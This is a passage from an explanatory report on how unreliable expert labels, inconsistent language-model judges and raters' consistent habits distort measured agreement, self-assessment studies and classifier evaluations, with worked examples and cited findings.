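Sometimes researchers have so few repeated ratings that they can hardly estimate a ceiling. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 set-ups of language-model judges against workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Only one worker rated each response, so nobody could measure how closely two workers would agree, or whether one worker would give the same rating again.

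Lyu and Thompson could still estimate how reliable the average rating for an occupation was. They repeatedly split each occupation's raters into two halves and found a median correlation of 0.049 between the halves' averages. After adjusting for each half having only half the ratings, they got a reliability of 0.093, which implies a ceiling on correlation of √0.093, or about 0.30. They call this figure "assumption-dependent" and say it is not a universal ceiling for judges.

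Their caution is justified. The two halves of an occupation's raters judged different responses, so the low correlation reflects differences between the responses as well as between the workers. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported interval for the correlation between halves, 0.010 to 0.087, corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. On a separate set of ratings, one judge had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the workers' occupation averages. As a rough illustration, dividing 0.20 by those ceilings gives anything from 0.5 to 1.4, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The ceiling also depends on the level of averaging. For 21 broad job families, reliability was 0.731, which would put the ceiling at about 0.85.

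Random errors in the workers' ratings can't explain why the judges' scores were also too high or too low on average. Errors that average out to zero reduce a correlation, but they don't change the expected difference between two averages. On a nine-point scale, Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses an average of 3.23 points lower than the workers did, a difference that a correlation doesn't measure.

### When the program is inconsistent too

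So far the program has always given the same recording the same score. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a language-model judge can score the same item differently from one run to the next. The formula then has to include the judge's reliability as well as the expert's. If the judge's reliability is 0.81 and the expert's is 0.64, the ceiling for a single run is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. A measured correlation of 0.60 then corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.83.

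Whether to correct for the judge's inconsistency depends on how the organisers will use the judge. If they will run it once per recording, its random errors will affect the trainees' scores, so they should correct only for the expert's errors, which gives a correlation of 0.75. Correcting for the judge's errors as well gives 0.83, which applies to the judge's average score over many runs.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six types of image-recognition network to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people. The average ratings of 25 people had a reliability of 0.67, so the ceiling for a perfectly consistent network was 0.82. They trained each type of network ten times, and the predictions of different runs correlated at 0.81 to 0.91. Taking this inconsistency into account as well lowered the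 ceilings to between 0.74 and 0.78. The networks' actual correlations with the average ratings were 0.50 to 0.63. One of the two most consistent networks, with a reliability of 0.91, was among the least accurate, with a correlation of 0.51, so inconsistency doesn't explain its poor result.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured the self-consistency of three language-model judges. In one test, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with the article it summarised. Each judge labelled every summary three times with the same instructions and settings. The researchers compared the labels with human ones by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

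| Judge | Alpha, three runs | Single run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The ratings are categories, so Spearman's formula doesn't apply directly, but here too accuracy improves because some of the random errors cancel out.

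Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with a single run, no more than the typical variation between runs. A better reason to keep sampling, based on the table, is that a majority vote can't improve on identical runs.

The judges were less consistent when they had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie. Alpha was between 0.27 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of cases. A program can repeat itself perfectly, and GPT-4o was more consistent than the human annotator in the study of news topics. So there is no reason for people's self-agreement to be an upper limit on the self-consistency to expect from judges, although Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest it would be.

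Newer judges can be very consistent, at least when temperature, the setting that controls random sampling, is low. At temperature zero, the model is meant to choose the most likely word every time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, three times at this setting. The model gave 94% of the items the same score in all three runs, and its reliability was 0.977, which would lower the ceiling on correlation by only about 1%. But temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public services, found that GPT-4o Mini's scores still varied between runs.

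*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be affected by something irrelevant, such as the order in which it sees two responses. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 when comparing two responses. An unbiased judge that saw every pair in both orders would choose the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.4 points.

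Repeating the same prompt also can't show how much a score depends on the prompt's wording. Li and Ni gave 15 small language models multiple-choice questions with four versions of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They read off the answers without random sampling, so the same prompt always gave the same result. But when they used one version of the prompt to measure each question's difficulty for a model, the reliability across versions was at most 0.65.

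If the organisers always use the same prompt, the effects of its particular wording are part of the program's repeatable score, and repeated runs give the right reliability for the formula. To learn how well the model could judge patience under any reasonable wording, they also need to vary the prompt.

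## Why the noise lowers a classifier's score and people's self-ratings alike

The expert's random errors lower the measured agreement with the expert's marks, whether the other marks come from a classifier or from trainees rating their own conversations. Under fairly simple conditions, both scores shrink by the same rule. If the trainees match the expert less often than the classifier does, that alone doesn't show that people are poor judges of themselves, because the expert's errors account for part of the disagreement in both cases.

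### Two ways to match a recorded mark

Suppose the expert again marks each recording "pass" or "fail" with a flip rate of 0.15. A prediction can match the recorded mark in two ways. Either it equals the expert's usual label and the expert recorded that label, or it differs from the usual label and the expert slipped. If *A* is accuracy against the usual label and *e* is the flip rate, then

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

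Suppose the classifier gives the usual label on 90% of the 400 recordings and a group of trainees does so on 70%. (These trainees do worse than the ones in the original example, whose 70% was their measured accuracy.) The expected results are:

| | Classifier | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual label | 360 | 280 |
| – and the expert recorded it | 306 | 238 |
| Gives the other label | 40 | 120 |
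| – and the expert slipped | 6 | 18 |
| Matches the recorded mark | 312 (78%) | 256 (64%) |

The classifier loses 12 points and the trainees lose only 6. The better predictor loses more because the expert's slips can turn more of its right answers into apparent errors, and fewer of its errors into apparent right answers. Both scores move 30% of the way towards 50%, which is what someone would score by flipping a coin, with or without the slips. The classifier falls from 40 points above 50% to 28, and the trainees fall from 20 points above it to 14.

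Since 1 − 2*e* is positive, the expected order of the two scores never changes, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. The gap would be 10 points with a flip rate of 0.25 and 4 points with a flip rate of 0.40.

A smaller gap takes more recordings to detect. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the trainees', the classifier and a trainee disagree on about 34 of every 100 recordings. The classifier gives the usual label on 27 of those and the trainee on 7, but the classifier matches the recorded mark on only 24 and the trainee on 10. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, the organisers would need about 65 recordings if they knew the usual labels, but they need about 135 with the recorded marks. The required number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

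With more than two categories, a wrong prediction and a slip may not land on the same label. If the expert is equally likely to slip to each of the other categories, the formula for *K* categories is

measured accuracy = e/(K − 1) + [1 − Ke/(K − 1)]A

For three categories and the same flip rate, the two scores would be about 77% and 62%.

### Correlations keep their ratio

When the expert scores patience from 0 to 10, random errors in those scores multiply every correlation with them by the square root of the expert's reliability. With the factor of 0.80 from the earlier example, underlying correlations of 0.75 for the program and 0.50 for the trainees' self-ratings would become 0.60 and 0.40. The program's correlation is 1.5 times the trainees' in both cases, so the organisers can estimate this ratio without knowing how reliable the expert is.

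The ratio stays the same even if the expert is much less consistent on some recordings than on others, as long as the expert's random errors are unrelated to both sets of predictions. The errors on each recording average out to zero, so on average they don't change the covariance between the expert's scores and a predictor that has no information about them.

Accuracy needs a further condition, because a slip on a pass-or-fail mark doesn't average out. It always moves the mark away from the usual label, so it matters which recordings the slips fall on. If flip rates vary and *ē* is their average, the formula becomes

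measured accuracy = ē + (1 − 2ē)A − 2C

where *C* is the covariance, across recordings, between the expert's flip rate and the predictor's chance of giving the usual label. The two scores shrink by the same rule only if *C* is the same for both predictors.

Suppose the flip rate is 0.05 on the clear half of the recordings and 0.25 on the borderline half, which again averages 0.15. Three groups of trainees could all match the usual label 70% of the time and still get different scores:

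| | Clear recordings | Borderline recordings | Against usual label | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 90% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Trainees, equally good on both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| Trainees, better on clear ones | 90% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Trainees, better on borderline ones | 50% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

Most predictors are probably less accurate on borderline recordings, so the expert's slips there lower their scores less. Trainees could be an exception, because they know what they were trying to do when a remark was ambiguous. If so, the slips can make trainees score below a classifier that they outperform. Suppose trainees gave the expert's usual label on 66% of the clear recordings and 90% of the borderline ones, and the classifier did so on 90% and 60%. Overall, trainees would give the usual label more often than the classifier, 78% to 75%, but their measured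 accuracy would be 67%, against about 70% for the classifier.

Marking the recordings a second time wouldn't show whether the classifier or the trainees are better on the borderline cases, because when the expert's two marks differ, any prediction matches exactly one of them. The organisers can, however, check how often the classifier and the trainees disagree on those recordings. If they rarely disagree, neither has much of an advantage there and the problem is small.

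The same complication arises when the expert makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose half of the conversations deserve a fail, and the expert passes 25% of those by mistake but fails only 5% of the good ones. Trainees who usually pass themselves might be right about 95% of the good conversations and 45% of the bad ones. They are still right 70% of the time overall, but they score 69% instead of 64%, because they often pass the bad conversations that the expert passes by mistake.

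### Labels given after seeing another rating

The formula assumes that whoever made the prediction doesn't know about the expert's slips. The expert may also see the prediction before marking. If the expert simply adopts the classifier's mark on 20% of the recordings, the classifier's measured accuracy rises from 78% to 82%. The trainees stay at about 64%, so the classifier's lead over them widens from 14 points to 18. If the expert adopts the classifier's mark on 40% of the recordings, its measured accuracy rises to 87%, above the 85% ceiling for an expert who marks independently.

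If the expert saw the trainees' marks first, the comparison would favour the trainees instead. If the expert adopted 20% of those marks, the trainees would score 71% and the classifier 76%.

A retest may not expose this. If the expert sees the same suggestions on both passes and copies the same 20% of them, those marks match. Self-agreement rises from 74.5% to about 80%, and the expert looks more consistent than they are.

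Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested how a model's suggestions change people's labels. Eighteen annotators divided surveillance-style videos into events and marked each event as normal or abnormal. Each annotator labelled five videos from scratch and five others with the model's suggestions already on the screen. Six annotators labelled each of the 30 videos, for a total of 180 sessions.

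Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators agree more. On a chance-corrected measure of how similarly two people divided and labelled a video, agreement was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without. They converged mostly on when events began and ended. The variety of event labels hardly changed, and the variety of normal-or-abnormal marks fell slightly.

The annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and reversed the normal-or-abnormal mark in 32% of cases. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that the suggestions could still have influenced them more subtly, since people can edit a suggestion and stay close to it. The annotators kept about two thirds of the suggested marks, but they might have chosen many of those anyway. Measuring the influence would require knowing how often the annotators who saw no suggestions chose the same marks.

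Some evidence suggests that the labels shifted towards the model's output. In 25 of the 30 videos, the segments people marked with its help formed tighter groups when measured with the same kind of image representation that the model uses. Testing the model against those labels would probably overstate its accuracy. The risk may be greater for the counselling expert, because a pass-or-fail mark leaves nothing to edit and accepting a suggestion takes no effort.

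Discussion can make people's ratings dependent on each other in the same way. *Comparing self-assessment and instructor ratings* (Najström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 173 psychology students' ratings of their own recorded interviews with their instructors' ratings. The average totals were almost identical, at 26.00 and 26.19 in the first session and 28.86 and 28.87 a week later. The study concludes that students can assess themselves accurately.

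However, three or four students and an instructor watched and discussed each recording together before filling in their forms. Discussion can teach students what the instructor looks for, as the course intends, but it can also pass on the instructor's random errors. If the instructor criticises a question that they would have accepted on another day, a student who hears the criticism may mark the question down too.

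Matching averages are also weak evidence of accuracy, because half the students could overrate themselves while the other half underrate themselves, and the errors would cancel out. For the attention subscale in the first session, the published means, standard deviations and *t* statistic imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between students' and instructors' ratings.

### Self-ratings that change from day to day

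A classifier usually gives the same answer every time, but a trainee might pass their own conversation today and fail it next week. If trainees depart from their usual answers at rate *f*, and their usual answers match the expert's usual labels at rate *B*, a single set of their answers matches those labels at rate *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*B*. The expert's own inconsistency lowers that figure further.

Suppose both flip rates are 0.15 and the slips are independent. If the trainees' usual answers match the expert's usual label on 90% of recordings, a single set of their answers matches it on 78%. The expert's own slips then lower the measured accuracy to just under 70%. In the original example, the classifier scored 78% and the trainees 70%. The trainees' usual answers could therefore match the expert's usual label as often as the classifier's output does, and the whole gap could exist because each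 trainee answered only once.

The organisers could check how consistently trainees rate themselves by asking them to mark the same conversations again after a few weeks. As with an inconsistent program, they should correct for the inconsistency if they want to know how well trainees understand their own performance, but not if they want to replace the expert's mark with a single self-rating.

### Speakers who answer a different question

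The expert marks whether a trainee heard the client's problem out before giving advice. A trainee filling in the same form may instead consider whether they were kind, or whether the client seemed grateful at the end. The trainee's answers could be perfectly consistent and well founded and still match the expert's poorly. A classifier trained on the expert's labels, by contrast, learns the expert's interpretation of the question.

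In medical education, supervisors and students often appear to judge by different criteria. *Measuring Self-assessment* (Ward, Gruppen and Regehr, 2002), a review of methods in 67 studies, cites evidence that clinical supervisors emphasise knowledge and reasoning while students give more weight to other abilities. In one study, medical students drew up their own criteria at the start of a placement, and both they and the staff used those criteria to rate the students at the end. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, which is high for this field.

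Even people who agree about the question can use a scale differently. Ward and colleagues imagine four students who each give themselves 5 out of 7, while an expert gives them 7, 5, 3 and 1. They treat the correlation as zero because the self-ratings don't vary. But each student also rated the other three, and all of them ranked the four correctly. The best student's highest rating was 5, while the weakest student rated everyone between 5 and 6.5.

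Showing people sample performances before they rate themselves might lead them to use the rating scale more similarly. Ward and colleagues describe a study in which doctors rated four recorded interviews of varying quality, and researchers used those ratings to rescale the doctors' self-ratings. In the original analysis, rescaling didn't improve the correlation between the self-ratings and the experts' ratings.

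People in a conversation may also rate it differently from outside observers because they want different things from it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges of supportive conversations. The models' median agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.60, while the crowdworkers' was 0.20. But the people seeking support had also rated nine aspects of empathy themselves, and on six of these the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Whether crowdworkers appear to be worse judges than experts therefore depends on whose ratings are treated as correct.

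Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found a similar gap between how satisfied people said they were after searching for information by chat and how satisfied outsiders judged them to be. The outsiders discussed and revised their ratings to reach a consensus, which should have removed some of their random errors, but their ratings still differed considerably from the users' own. Participants in both studies rated what they received from someone else, so neither study measures how well speakers know their own behaviour.

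### Expert standards in studies of self-assessment

Researchers have often concluded that people assess themselves badly. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier review of 44 studies in which the correlation between self-ratings and an outside measure averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.82. The outside measure was often an expert's rating, and only a few of the studies they examined reported how reliable the experts were.

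The experts' reliability varied greatly among the studies that reported it. The next table applies three of the reported values to the average correlation of 0.39 to show how much the interpretation of that correlation could depend on the experts' reliability. The last column gives the correlation corrected for their unreliability.

| What the experts rated | Experts' reliability | Ceiling | 0.39 after correction |
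|---|---|---|---|
| Months of work on an orthopaedic ward | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| One interview with an actor playing a patient | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Recorded interviews, two communication experts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The same 0.39 could therefore mean that people assess themselves poorly, or that they do it fairly well but are being compared with a poor standard. These reliabilities come from comparing different experts, so if a study uses only one expert, having that expert rate the same items again could give a higher ceiling.

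Ward and colleagues describe reliability as a "theoretical upper limit" on the correlation, although the limit is the square root of reliability. They do use the square root in the correction they recommend. Their example is the study of interviews with actors, in which the correction raised the correlation between students and experts from 0.43 to 0.58. Correcting with the average reliability of 0.70 would raise it only to 0.51. The original study may have averaged corrections made for individual students, which could explain the difference, but this is unclear from the published summary.

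Classmates' ratings provide a better argument against blaming the experts. Ward and colleagues cite six studies in which classmates' ratings were more accurate than self-ratings. If both kinds of rating cover the same performances and are compared with the same experts' ratings, random errors in the experts' ratings shrink both correlations by the same factor and can't explain why classmates do better. But an average of several classmates' ratings would have an advantage, because the classmates' random errors partly cancel out.

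The comparison between groups of trainees in *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program* is less secure. Trainee animal surgeons and three experts rated the trainees' operations. Agreement (kappa) between self-ratings and each expert's ratings was 0.35, 0.40 and 0.31 for residents, the more advanced trainees, and 0, 0 and 0.1 for interns. Residents agreed more closely than interns with every expert, but the experts could have rated the interns' work less consistently, and chance could also explain much of the difference in a small pilot study.

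Studies that test an automated rating and self-ratings against the same human judgments seem to be rare. *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), by Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, comes close. They built an algorithm that estimates from someone's wording how willing they are to engage with opposing views. When government executives discussed contentious policies with one another, they were considered better teammates if the algorithm or their partners rated them as more receptive, but not if they rated themselves that way.

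The algorithm and the self-ratings were compared with the same opinions about who was a good teammate, so random errors in those opinions probably don't explain the difference in their results. However, receptiveness and being a good teammate are different qualities, and each executive may have had their own idea of what a high rating meant, while an algorithm applies one scale to everybody.

Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, collected both kinds of rating but for different purposes. GPT-5.4 rated three communication skills from transcripts of conversations with actors playing patients, and its overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of five sources of human ratings. Each human source's ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.83 with the average of the other four. The model had a slight advantage because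 it was compared with an average of five sources, which is usually more reliable than an average of four.

Fifty-nine clinicians and students then practised with AI patients. Afterwards they rated their own skills at 3.75 to 4.08 out of 5 on average, and 71% said their communication had improved. Only the model scored these conversations, and its average score rose from 0.40 in the first session to 0.47 in the second. Both the self-reports and the model's scores indicate improvement overall, but they don't show whether the people who reported improvement were the ones who improved. To compare the two kinds of rating fairly, Hasan and colleagues would need human ratings of the same 118 conversations.

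### How an unreliable standard can create overconfidence

An unreliable standard can also distort findings about who overrates themselves. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test tended to greatly overestimate themselves. According to *Skill and self-knowledge*, participants in the bottom quarter on a test of logical reasoning scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves, on average, at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack it can't see their own mistakes.

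Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Most people think they are better than average, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. Part of their argument was that tests are unreliable. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, set this part out in two equations:

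test score = skill + luck

overestimation = expected score − test score = overconfidence − luck

Luck appears in both equations with opposite signs, so someone who is unlucky on the test looks both less skilled and more overconfident than they are.

The expert's scores can create the same illusion on the counselling course. Suppose every trainee knows exactly what score the expert would give them on average and reports that number. Because the expert's reliability is 0.64, trainees whom the expert scored two points below the course average will typically report a score only 1.28 points below it. They appear to overrate themselves by 0.72 points, even though their self-ratings are accurate. Trainees whom the expert scored two points above the course average appear to underrate themselves by the same amount.

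More generally, let overconfidence change by β points for each point of skill. The slope researchers would observe between overestimation and test scores is then

β − (1 + β)(1 − reliability)

In this example β is 0 and the observed slope is −0.36.

Krueger and Mueller tried to remove the problem by using one test to measure skill and another to calculate overestimation, and they no longer found the effect. But according to Feld and colleagues, scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.17 for difficult questions and 0.56 for easy ones. With such a noisy measure of skill, Krueger and Mueller could easily have missed a real relationship between skill and overestimation.

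In reply, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, estimated the test's reliability in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), corrected for it, and still found the effect. Feld and colleagues object that the correction divided the slope for overestimation by the test's reliability, although luck in the test score still affected both the overestimation and the score it was compared with. For the perfectly self-aware trainees, this would turn the spurious slope of −0.36 into −0.56, when the correct slope is 0. Dividing the slope for self-ratings would work. Self-ratings rise by 0.64 points for each point of the expert's score, and 0.64 / 0.64 = 1, so they rise by one point for each point of skill.

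In their own study, Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their exam grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks in advance. Students who came within a quarter of a point had a chance to win a voucher. For the 67 students with complete data, overestimation fell by 0.77 points for each extra point on the exam.

To separate skill from luck on the day of the exam, the researchers used each student's average first-year grade. Luck in the later exam can't have affected those grades, so the researchers estimated the slope from the differences in exam results that the grades predicted. The slope became −0.60. Together, the two slopes imply that the exam had a reliability of about 0.58 and that its unreliability accounts for a little over a fifth of the original slope.

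Most of the effect therefore remained. By the published estimates, a student at the 10th percentile of skill overestimated their grade by about 1.8 points (the paper's text gives 1.41), and one at the 90th percentile underestimated theirs by 0.2. If good luck in the first year made some students overconfident about later exams, the true relationship would be even stronger.

This doesn't confirm Kruger and Dunning's explanation. Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* argues that test unreliability was always the smaller objection. If people are unsure how well they did, their estimates tend to be closer to the average than their scores, even when the test is perfectly reliable. It cites a simulation of 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19, which reproduced the familiar pattern even though nobody in it lacked insight. The least skilled Maastricht students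 did overestimate themselves most, but they may have been only as uncertain as everyone else.

### What a low score reveals about self-knowledge

If the trainees' self-ratings match the expert's labels on 64% of recordings, some of the mismatches on the other 36% may be the expert's slips rather than the trainees' misjudgments. With a flip rate of 0.15, even trainees who always knew the expert's usual label would be expected to match only 85% of the time. But random slips don't explain every low score. At the same flip rate, a measured accuracy of 52% corresponds to only about 53% against the usual label, which is still close to guessing, assuming the slips are spread evenly.

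If the trainees' self-ratings score well below the classifier, that is stronger evidence of a real difference, because the expert's slips affect both scores. It is not yet evidence of poor self-knowledge, since the trainees may be inconsistent or may understand the question differently. The organisers could test for this by having each trainee mark some classmates' recordings on the same form. Suppose trainees match the expert on 75% of those recordings, while the trainees who made them match on 64% when rating themselves. Something about judging oneself must then explain most of the gap, because the trainees evidently understand the form well enough to apply it to others, and both sets of ratings are compared with the same expert's marks.

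A trainee's self-rating may differ from the expert's rating because of vanity, or because the trainee knows something the expert doesn't. For example, a trainee who stayed silent because they had stopped paying attention may mark the conversation as a failure, while the expert mistakes the silence for patient listening and passes it. If the expert makes the same mistake every time, listening again won't stop the trainee's honest answer from counting as an error.

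## Errors a rater repeats consistently

A retest can reveal only errors that change from one marking to the next. Suppose the expert on the counselling course treats every question that begins "Have you tried" as advice and fails any trainee who asks one early on, although the course's rules count such a question as listening. On 40 of the 400 recordings, the trainee fails only for this reason and should have passed. The expert marks the other 360 correctly and never changes a mark. Self-agreement is then 100%, the flip rate is zero and the ceiling is 100%, even though 10% of the marks are wrong.

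| | Matches the expert | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that is always right | 360 (90%) | 400 (100%) |
| Classifier that copies the expert | 400 (100%) | 360 (90%) |

Measured accuracy ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order, and having the expert mark the recordings ten more times would not change that, because the expert would repeat the same errors. The expert's self-agreement limits measured accuracy but does not indicate accuracy against the truth.

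To get from one to the other, the organisers would need to know how often the expert's usual label is wrong. Call that share *c*, and let *A* be the classifier's accuracy against the usual label. With two categories, a classifier that departs from a wrong label must be right. If it does so on a share *x* of all items,

accuracy against the truth = A − c + 2x

Here *x* can be anything from 0 to the smaller of *c* and 1 − *A*, as long as *c* is no larger than *A*. So if the expert is wrong on 10% of recordings, a classifier that matches the usual label on 90% could be correct on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them.

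Most raters probably make both consistent and random errors. If this expert also made random errors on 10% of recordings, the copying classifier would score 90% and the always-correct classifier would score 82%. A retest of the expert would account for 10 of the 18 points the always-correct classifier lost, and the organisers would blame the classifier for the other eight.

*Domain-specific AI segmentation of IMPDH2 rod/ring structures in mouse embryonic stem cells* provides a possible real case from microscopy. A model marked a ring-like structure that is visible in the image but that the expert had not labelled. This counts as a mistake by the model when it is scored against the expert. It is unknown whether the expert would have missed the ring on a second look.

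Consistent errors can also distort comparisons between groups. If one of two teaching methods encourages trainees to ask "Have you tried" questions, the expert's habit will make that method look worse, whereas evenly spread random slips would only make the difference between methods look smaller. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators who recorded side effects in a drug trial. One made random errors, which shrank the drug's estimated effect to 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall but undercounted side effects in one group. Their estimates were further from the true effect, at 0.37 for the annotator who missed cases among treated patients and 1.43 for the one who missed cases among the controls.

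### How a classifier learns a rater's habits

Training adjusts a classifier to reproduce its training labels as closely as it can from the information it is given about each item. Random slips are unrelated to the words in a transcript, so with enough examples they largely cancel out. But a habit recurs whenever the same phrase does, and nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a genuine rule of the task. The main protection is that the classifier may lack the information it would need to learn the habit. If the expert habitually failed trainees with a flat voice, for example, a classifier given only transcripts could hardly learn to do the same.

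Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed the difference between random and consistent errors using artificial data, for which they knew the correct labels. They gave 3,000 items one of five labels, added errors like those of a human coder, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. They scored each test against both the labels with errors and the correct ones. When the errors were random, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the simulated coder overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be too high.

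That happened when kappa between two simulated coders fell below a level that depended on how well the correct labels could be predicted. The level was about 0.55 for the most predictable labels, between 0.67 and 0.8 for moderately predictable ones, and could be above 0.8 for the least predictable. Many researchers consider a kappa between 0.67 and 0.8 tolerable. Self-agreement would be an even less reliable warning sign, because a coder who overused the label on the same items every time would have a kappa of 1 with themselves.

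Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are associated. An association indicates a pattern that a classifier could learn, though finding none doesn't rule out a pattern. The test doesn't work for pass-or-fail marks, because two coders who disagree always have opposite labels. The organisers could instead check whether one expert fails most of the disputed recordings.

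Classifiers trained on real people's labels also take on those people's habits. Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues (2020), in *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses*, asked five experts to outline cell nuclei in images of mouse brains. They trained some models on a single expert's outlines and others on an estimate of the truth that combined all five experts' outlines. In most cases, a single-expert model matched its own expert better than the experts matched one another. But the single-expert models were further from the combined estimate than the models trained on it. That comparison favours the combined models, since they were scored against an estimate from the same five people whose outlines they were trained on, but it shows that a model that closely matches one expert may not match experts in general.

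Raters can have labeling habits even on simple tasks. *JAX Animal Behavior System (JABS), a genetics-informed, end-to-end advanced behavioral phenotyping platform* describes classifiers that detect when a mouse turns left or right. All of them had good accuracy, but those trained on different people's labels gave different predictions for the same videos.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language models on examples from people whose work was not in the training data. In some datasets, accuracy fell in about half of the cases, by up to 10 points. These people both wrote and labelled the examples, so their writing style may explain part of the drop.

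### Why the classifier can outscore a better judge

A classifier that has learned the expert's habit has an advantage over any person who doesn't share it. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of the 360 recordings that the expert marked correctly, and repeats the expert's mistake on 36 of the other 40. A second expert is right 95% of the time and the trainees are right 85% of the time, on both groups of recordings. The results would be:

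| | Matches the first expert | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the first expert's marks | 378 (94.5%) | 346 (86.5%) |
| Second expert | 344 (86%) | 380 (95%) |
| Trainees rating themselves | 312 (78%) | 340 (85%) |

The classifier scores 8.5 points higher than the second expert, although the second expert is right 8.5 points more often. It scores 16.5 points higher than the trainees, but only 1.5 of those points reflect better judgment. Random errors spread evenly over the recordings shrink the measured gap between two predictors, but a habit of the rater's that only one predictor has learned can widen or reverse it.

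The design of a comparison can also make a program look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined language models that judge computer code and the messages describing it. Researchers often compare a model with the median of several people's ratings, but compare the people with one another. The people face a harder test because individual ratings are noisier than a median. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others, the best models from the original studies scored below the human raters overall. On disputed code summaries, one model still seemed to have an advantage, but so did a human rater when the researchers put that person in the model's place.

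### Scoring predictions against each person's stable view

People who label the same items may each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to remove people's random errors while keeping their stable disagreements. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments. Between four and ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and 100,696 of the labels were repeats by the same person.

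Researchers usually reduce such data to one majority label per comment. The best published model had an ROC AUC of 0.95 against those labels.

Gordon and colleagues first estimated flip rates. People contradict themselves more often on contested comments, so the researchers sorted comments into 20 groups by the share of annotators who had called them toxic. In the group where that share was between 55% and 60%, repeated labels differed 29.1% of the time. The formula for equal flip rates then gives a flip rate of 17.6%.

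Next they worked out which split of stable views would produce the observed labels. Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, and let *q* be the share of people whose usual label is "toxic". Then

0.6 = q × (1 − 0.176) + (1 − q) × 0.176

and *q* is about 0.65. Random slips had made a 65–35 split look like 60–40.

Finally, they drew ten labels for each comment from the estimated split and scored predictions against all ten. This scoring treats each person as right about their own view, so any yes-or-no prediction for a contested comment will be wrong for somebody.

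To find out how well a classifier could do, they tested an ideal one that always gives the majority's label:

| Labels used for scoring | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each person's label as recorded | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Each person's estimated stable view | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The 0.95 measures how well a real model predicts the majority's verdict, while the 0.73 measures how well that verdict itself predicts one person's stable view. Because these are different tasks, the difference between the scores is not a count of the model's mistakes. When Gordon and colleagues changed the scoring, a real model they had trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726, almost level with the ideal classifier.

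Random error explains little of the ideal classifier's losses. Removing it raised the score from 0.697 to 0.734, about an eighth of the way to a perfect score. By this estimate, the remaining losses come from people who would still disagree even if none of them made random errors.

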